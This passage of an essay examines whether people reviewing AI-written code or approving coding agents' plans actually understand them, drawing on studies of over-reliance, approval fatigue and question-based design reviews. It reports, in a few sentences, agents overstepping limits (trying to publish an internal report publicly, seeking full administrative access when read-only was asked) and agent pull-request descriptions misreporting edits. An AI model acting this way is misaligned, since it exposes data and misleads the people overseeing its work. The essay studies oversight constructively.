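|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 percent | 3.99 |
| True but incomplete | 54.3 percent | 4.25 |

The rise in confidence is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in accuracy is less certain, because incomplete explanations did significantly worse only in comparison with exact ones.

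A summary of the date fix could mislead a reviewer in the same way. "The function now reports an error when it can't read the text" is true, but it leaves out that a blank field also causes an error. The reviewer may think only of misspelt dates, agree that an error is sensible, and feel that they understand the change.

The experiment used short functions and explanations written mainly by older models, and the participants judged assertions, so the effect may be larger or smaller in code review. But the task resembles checking a summary against a diff. Programmers who accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, compared with 123 for those who rejected it. A plausible statement seems to have given them a reason to stop reading, like the documentation that misled the experienced programmer in the personnel-records study.

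Completely false descriptions may be less of a problem than incomplete ones. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) classified only 1.7 percent of agent-written pull requests as having descriptions that seriously disagreed with the code. Some described edits the agent never made, and others understated how much it changed. The paper suggests quick checks, such as whether the diff is empty or the description is too short for the amount of code, but neither would catch a false claim like "All callers updated."

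An error can also spread when one AI tool relies on another. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a tool links a small change to the wrong issue and the author accepts the link without checking. The next tool uses that issue to summarise the change, and another relies on the summary to choose a reviewer, who turns out to have the wrong expertise.

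### Experiments that tested understanding

Developers often report that AI summaries help them. In *Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification* (2025), nine participants said the summaries helped them understand code they hadn't written, and one welcomed the time saved on reading documentation. This is some evidence that summaries help people find their way around code, but it can't show whether the participants understood the code correctly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office work in which fluent AI help left people feeling that they understood a lot when they had learned the least.

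Several recent studies tested understanding directly, but in people who wrote or modified code with AI, not people who reviewed a colleague's change. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared users of coding agents with users of chatbots. Agent users who reviewed each edited file understood the code better than those who accepted edits automatically, but less well than the average chatbot user. This suggests that reviewing helps but doesn't fully replace the understanding people gain by working on the code themselves. But the users chose how carefully to review, so the more careful ones may have been better at understanding code anyway.

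In *ChatGPT* (2026), ten developers had to complete an unfinished registration feature in unfamiliar code. Two of the three who succeeded with AI had only medium comprehension scores, while all three developers with medium scores and no AI failed. The sample is tiny, but the result illustrates how AI can make working code weaker evidence that its author understood the problem.

People may notice that they understand generated code less well in general, but not in a particular case. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports interviews with 33 participants after an experiment in which they wrote some code themselves and generated other code. All of them agreed that they generally understand generated code less well, but about half reported no difference when they rated their understanding of the code they had just written and the code they had just generated.

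None of these studies gave reviewers an AI summary of a change and then tested what they knew about the change. Tufano and colleagues list three earlier experiments that used questionnaires to measure how well reviewers understood a change, each with between 10 and 14 participants, but all three tested other kinds of tools. Researchers could use the same method to test AI summaries. They could give a summary to a randomly chosen half of reviewers, ask everyone what happens when a customer leaves the date of birth blank, and record how confident they are. If the summary raised confidence but not the number of correct answers, it would be making approval easier without adding to understanding.

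### Catching more defects with less understanding

A company may care more about how many defects reach its customers than about what each reviewer knows. *The End of Code Review* (2026) calls the combination of AI coding and human review "a dead end". It argues that coding agents should take over inspection altogether, because people reading a diff are poorly placed to catch the deep logical errors that AI-written code may contain.

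*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for relying on AI reviewers. The researchers collected 1,000 past changes from open source projects, each with a bug that people had later confirmed. The best AI reviewer found 71.9 percent of the bugs within its five most important comments, compared with 47.7 percent for a model released about five months earlier. It also found 64.2 percent of the bugs that the original human reviewers had missed and that people discovered only after the change was merged.

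This measure doesn't count false alarms, so four of the five comments could be wrong or trivial. The AI reviewers also did worse on 800 changes from company codebases, where finding the bug more often required knowledge of the project. They did worse on bugs that involved several parts of the code, too. In some cases they relied on a misleading description, so the claim "All callers updated" could mislead both the tool and the person. Yang and colleagues conclude that people still need to take part in review.

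A reviewer and an AI tool together can catch more defects than the reviewer alone, even if the reviewer pays less attention. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 defects, and a reviewer working alone would find 50. If an AI tool finds 70, and the reviewer relies on it so much that they find only a fifth of the other 30, together they catch 76. If the tool finds only 40 and the reviewer relies on it just as much, they catch 52, barely more than the reviewer would alone. If the reviewer still found half of the defects the tool missed, the totals would be 85 and 70.

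Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers read the code first and the AI review afterwards. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence from other kinds of decisions that people rely less on an AI's advice when they must decide before seeing it. This order saves no time, so it makes most sense for changes like the date fix, where a defect may depend on something outside the code. Explanations also reduce over-reliance when they are easy to check. A comment that a blank date of birth produces an error is easier to verify than a general warning about the callers, because the reviewer can try it.

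Counting defects leaves out the other benefits of review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open source projects and found that over 95 percent of AI comments were about defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers also asked questions to understand the change and shared knowledge. If they stop doing this, a team could have fewer defects this year but nobody who knows why the date function reports an error.

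The loss could eventually affect how many defects reviewers find, too. Some practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* expect shallow review to weaken reviewers' skills, leaving them less able to check AI-written code later, though others think AI help could make reviewers more skilled. A company could test this by withholding the tool from a small random sample of changes each month and checking whether its reviewers still found as many defects.

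## Approving long plans written by AI systems

A coding agent can show a person its plan before it writes any code. Correcting a misunderstanding then may take one sentence, while correcting it later may mean reviewing and discarding hundreds of lines. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that developers do much of their supervision during planning so that they have less to do afterwards. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

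### From the plan to the work

Several coding agents have a separate planning mode. According to Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the agent asks clarifying questions, researches the codebase and writes a plan that the user can edit before clicking to build it. Google's Gemini CLI has a similar mode, which *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes as read-only. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) writes plans with seven sections: the goal, the context, the files to modify, the files to create, the steps, the criteria for checking the result, and the risks.

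The user then approves the plan or asks for changes. *Choose a permission mode*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's documentation from April 2026, lists four options in Claude Code. The user can approve the plan and let the agent work in "auto mode", approve it and accept all file edits, approve it and review each edit by hand, or keep planning. In auto mode, a second AI model, instead of the user, checks the agent's actions.

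This choice matters because the plan doesn't limit what the agent can do. The permission mode sets which actions need the user's consent, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Ronacher examined the program in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025) and found that a plan was an ordinary text file. If the plan names two files and the agent edits a third, nothing in the text prevents it. A user who reviews each edit would see the extra edit, but a user in auto mode might not.

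Approving a plan also can't cover problems that arise only during the work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which the automatic check blocked. Someone who had approved the step "upload the report" would have had no reason to expect the agent to try publishing it publicly.

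Planning modes don't always prevent changes before approval. According to xAI's *Plan Mode*, the agent can't use its editing tools on the code until the user approves, but shell commands can still write to files. When planning ends, any earlier setting that automatically approves actions takes effect again.

The plan may be the last thing the user has to approve. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes requests for confirmation during a task as extremely rare, and says agents paused mainly when they couldn't continue, for example because they lacked a password. Some tools add a check at the end. According to Replit's *Plan mode*, background tasks wait by default for the user to review and apply the changes, though users can switch this off.

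### A reviewer's questions applied to a plan

Suppose the agent is asked to stop invoices from going out without a due date, and proposes these steps:

1. Change the date function to report an error when it can't read the text.
2. Update all callers to handle the error.
3. Add tests for unreadable dates.
4. Run all the tests.

The table applies some of the questions that Tao and colleagues put to Microsoft engineers.

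| Question | What the plan shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Why make the change? | The goal, which the user can compare with the request | Little, if the goal matches the request |
| Is it correct? | What the date function should do | Whether the code will do it |
| Is it complete? | A step for updating the callers | Whether the agent has found all 30 |
| Does it break anything elsewhere? | Only that callers will "handle" an error | What customers see when they leave their date of birth blank |
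| Do other places need a similar change? | Nothing | Whether there is a copy of the function in the payroll code |

The reason for the change is even easier to learn than in code review, because the approver usually asked for the work and mainly has to check whether the agent interpreted the request correctly. The hardest questions for code reviewers remain hard, and some become harder because there is no new code to run. For example, testing the sign-up form can't show how it will behave after the planned edit.

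A plan is most useful for judging the design. The user can still decide that the function should keep returning an empty value and that only the invoicing code should reject it. But Ronacher found that Claude Code's planning instructions told the agent to include only its recommended approach. A user who wonders whether a different solution would work, as open source reviewers often did, has to think of alternatives or ask for them.

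The same instructions called for a plan short enough to scan quickly but detailed enough to carry out. Step 2 is easy to scan but covers 30 separate decisions. The user could ask the agent to list every caller and what it does with an empty value. This would make the plan much longer, but the user could then check each statement against the existing code.

Some developers ask for this kind of detail from the start. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* wrote a "change contract" listing the files the agent could edit, the behaviour to expect and what it must not touch. Others had several agents work on a plan and used their disagreements to find gaps. Either method could miss the blank date of birth, because the developer can't put it in the contract without knowing about it, and the agents won't disagree about it if they all overlook it.

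*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) looked at plan files in open source projects. The plans most often covered the steps, the files involved, and how to test the result, and the study suggests that a plan missing any of these is probably too vague. If the four-step plan for the date fix named the files, it would nearly pass this check but still omit the sign-up form. According to the study, the most pressing open question is whether plan files lead to better code.

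### People trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones

The most direct evidence on how people judge plans comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an experiment in which 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo for everyday tasks in a simulation. Three of the six plans were correct and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could intervene while the agent carried them out, and some could do both. The table shows the results for the 63 who could do neither.

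| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89 percent | 0 percent |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79 percent | 78 percent |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90 percent | 44 percent |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94 percent | 95 percent |
| Book flights | Correct | 87 percent | 98 percent |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81 percent | 6 percent |

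On average, 86 percent of participants trusted the flawed plans and 87 percent trusted the correct ones. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always left a transaction out. Almost nine in ten participants trusted this plan, even though a tutorial had explained the one-action limit beforehand.

Trusting a flawed plan sometimes still led to the right result. In the study, trust in the credit card plan counted as misplaced because the plan wasn't fully correct, but the agent usually paid the bill correctly anyway. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Someone who understood every step of that plan could still have received the wrong result 94 percent of the time.

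Being able to edit the plans did not make participants' trust more accurate. It also slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, mainly because participants made the correct plans worse. Editing helped with the currency exchange, but only 10 to 13 percent of participants who could edit that plan ended up with the right transactions. For the trip, intervening during the work helped more, raising the share of correct results from 6 to 23 percent among participants who couldn't edit the plan.

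The participants were recruited online and had little at stake, and the model is now old. A developer who knows the codebase might notice more, and a newer agent would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But if flawed plans become rarer, users will also have less reason to expect them.

### Missed faults in finished work

Newer experiments suggest that people often miss defects in agents' finished work unless there is a visible sign of trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, failed the checks, or had a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily identified the code that failed the checks, but they often missed the uncaught defects and still felt highly confident. They missed them either because their own checks were too general or because they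 misread the evidence of a defect.

A plan is like the code with a silent defect, because it can't fail a test until someone carries it out. In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews before the experiment, one person admitted to paying little attention to an agent's work as long as nothing went wrong. Someone who reads a plan this way sees no failure that would prompt them to look more closely.

A clearer display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of showing users the actions an agent had taken. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study covered past actions, so it is only indirect evidence about plans.

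### Approval rates for plans and single actions

Claude Code users seem to treat plans very differently from single actions. According to Anthropic's figures, they approved 97 percent of requests to take a single action, such as running a command, but rejected 39 percent of plans.

Anthropic doesn't explain what counts as a rejection. If asking for changes counts, the 39 percent rejection rate may reflect people improving plans that they later approve. If users eventually approved every plan, for example, that rate would mean about two requests for changes for every three plans approved. The rejections show that users often read enough of a plan to object to something, but not that they understood the plans they approved.

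Most commands are probably routine and safe, so the 97 percent figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's controlled test is stronger evidence. A research company hired 1,053 people for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 people, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent did after at least 50 earlier requests.

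Participants in the special test environment had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Even so, the drop from 17 to 5 percent fits what Anthropic had earlier called "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier approval rate of 93 percent for single actions, but the two rates may cover different users and commands, so they don't establish a trend.

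Users see far fewer plans than permission requests, which may be one reason they examine plans more closely. If agents presented a plan for every small edit, approving plans could become a habit too. Users' attention might also fall as they read a long plan, as it did between the first and last files in the code review experiment.

### Whether someone has to understand all 40 steps

Suppose a plan has 40 steps, and the person approving it has a 95 percent chance of understanding each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of understanding all of them is:

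0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

If a person had a 95 percent chance of understanding each step of a 40-step plan, independently of the other steps, they would misunderstand two steps on average and understand the whole plan only about 13 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of understanding the whole plan, they would need a 99.7 percent chance on each step.

In a real plan, understanding one step is unlikely to be independent of understanding the others. Someone who knows the invoicing code will probably understand all the invoicing steps, and someone who misunderstands what the date function returns may misread every step that uses it. If the 40 steps form eight groups of five, and the person understands all or none of each group, the chance of understanding the whole plan rises to 0.95⁸, or 66 percent. If the person always understands the whole plan or none of it, the chance is 95 percent.

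These higher figures are less reassuring than they look, because the average number of misunderstood steps is still two in every case and the misunderstandings occur together. With eight groups, a person who misunderstands anything misunderstands at least five steps, which may all concern the same part of the system. Dependence can also lower the chance of understanding the whole plan. If the person always misunderstood exactly two steps, but different ones each time, they would never understand a whole plan. A 95 percent chance of understanding each step is therefore compatible with any chance from 0 to 95 percent of understanding the whole plan.

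Some steps also matter much more than others. Suppose five of the 40 could delete data or affect customers, and the other 35 are easy to undo. At 95 percent per step, again assuming independence, the person has a 77 percent chance of understanding all five. Spending more time on those five might raise the chance to 99 percent for each of them and lower it to 90 percent for each of the others. The person would then have a 95 percent chance of understanding all five. The approval would be safer, even though the chance of understanding all 40 would drop from 13 to 2 percent.

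This works only if the approver can tell which steps are important. "Update all callers" could stop customers from signing up, even though it looks routine. The calculation also doesn't account for steps missing from the plan. A person could understand all 40 steps and still approve a plan that omits the payroll code.

### Reviews in which the designers ask the questions

Engineers faced a similar problem with long design documents. *Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) describes the usual review procedure at the time. Reviewers received a huge amount of documentation three or four weeks before a meeting and often read very little of it. At the meeting, the designers gave a presentation and the reviewers asked questions. Anyone who hadn't understood the design could avoid embarrassment by keeping quiet.

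Parnas and Weiss developed a different method while working on flight software for the US Navy's A-7E aircraft:

1. The designers write down the assumptions behind each part of the design. For a function that reports which mode the aircraft's system is in, one assumption was that changes of mode are instantaneous. The reviewer can compare such assumptions with the description of the function and look for contradictions.
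2. They define several narrow reviews. One might check whether the assumptions would still hold if the Navy replaced a device, and another whether the assumptions and functions are consistent.
3. They decide what expertise each review needs and then find people who have it. An expert on a device doesn't have to be a programmer.
4. They write questions that a reviewer can answer only by studying the document. Some ask the reviewer to write a short program that uses the design.
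5. The reviewers answer the questions in writing and can meet the designers if anything is unclear.
6. The designers read the answers and discuss them with each reviewer, who may have to defend them. They continue until both sides understand the issues, even if they still disagree, and the designers then revise the document.

Parnas and Weiss asked reviewers, "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" They didn't ask whether there was such an assumption, because a reviewer could answer "yes" without reading anything. Someone can likewise click an approval button without reading the plan.

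Parnas and Weiss report that they found many more errors than a conventional review would have, but they give no counts and didn't run a conventional review for comparison. Their method also changed several things at once, including who took part and how much each person had to read, so the questions may not have been the main reason for any increase in errors found. A lecture slide in the University of Washington's *Active design reviews* gives a rule of thumb that reviews from an assigned perspective catch 35 percent more defects than undirected ones, but it adds little because it presents no data.

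For the date fix, asking "Which step deals with the sign-up form, and what will customers see if they leave their date of birth blank?" would be better than asking "Does the plan cover all the callers?" The approver would look for the step and find that the plan never mentions the form. Someone who doesn't know about the form can't ask this, but a more general question might also reveal the problem. For example, the approver could be asked to pick three callers and explain what each one currently does with an empty value.

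The agent that wrote the plan is not the ideal source of questions about it. If it overlooked the sign-up form, its questions will probably leave out the form too. Parnas and Weiss had the designers write the questions, but also asked a few people for a general review in case the questions missed something.

Cursor and Gemini CLI already ask users questions before writing a plan, but they do so to learn what the user wants, not to check whether the user understands the plan. The same question can serve both purposes. If the agent asked whether the date function should still accept a blank field, the user might remember the form.

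### Questions before approving an AI's plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions help people judge AI plans. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained an error: a wrong step, a missing step or unnecessary steps. Each draft followed its plan, so participants could notice the error in either.

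Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another group had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

The group that looked for assumptions gave the most accurate verdicts, and the group that considered a failed step gave the least accurate. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so the simple comparison doesn't show that asking either question is better than asking none. Participants found the question about a failed step more helpful, so their preferences are a poor guide to which question works better.

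The researchers' second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It found that the people who looked for assumptions were less accurate than the control group. The order of the four groups is exactly reversed, and so is the difference between tasks with and without errors. Yet Ghosh and colleagues describe the order of the groups as consistent with the first analysis. They may have accidentally analysed wrong verdicts instead of correct ones, in which case the adjusted result would be evidence in favour of asking about assumptions. Until someone resolves the contradiction, we can't tell from the experiment whether the questions help.

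The questions were also much less demanding than Parnas and Weiss's. They had no right or wrong answers, participants could choose an assumption from a list, and nobody discussed the answers with them. A participant could pick a plausible assumption without checking it against the source material. A stricter version for coding plans could turn the approver's answers into tests. If the approver writes that customers can still leave the date of birth blank, the agent could add a test for this before changing the function. The test would then fail if the approver had misunderstood the plan or the agent had made a mistake.

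### Where the comparison with code review breaks down

Approving a plan is like reviewing code, since someone judges another's work from a short account of it and can easily settle for a shallow review. But many of the good reasons a reviewer has to trust a colleague may not apply to an AI system.

A human colleague who has doubts about the sign-up form will probably mention them, and one who finds that the agreed solution won't work will usually come back to discuss it. The agent that tried to publish the internal report looked for another way instead. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, but the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. People make such mistakes too, but a reviewer who has worked with someone for years has a better idea of which mistakes to expect.

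A human author is also accountable, whereas an agent has no job or reputation to lose. This is why some open source projects require a person to take responsibility for code that an agent writes. The person who approves a plan often requested the work and may later submit the result, so they are closer to an author than a reviewer. If they also approve the code, no second person has checked it.

Human authors can usually explain their reasons, although reviewers may have to wait for an answer. An agent is easier to question in some ways, because the approver doesn't have to worry about looking ignorant, holding up a colleague or hurting someone's feelings by rejecting a plan for the third time. This may be partly why users reject so many plans. But the approver has to check the agent's explanations against the code, and the agent may have no record of a conversation from months ago. Some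 open source projects keep the plan with the code, so later readers can at least see what the agent was supposed to do.

A code reviewer normally sees the edits that will enter the codebase, but someone approving a plan sees only a description of work that hasn't been done yet and may turn out differently. A partial understanding of the plan is less risky if another person will review the code before the team merges it. But if the agent will delete customer records or send invoices while carrying out the plan, a later code review can't undo the harm, so the approver needs to understand those steps before the agent starts.
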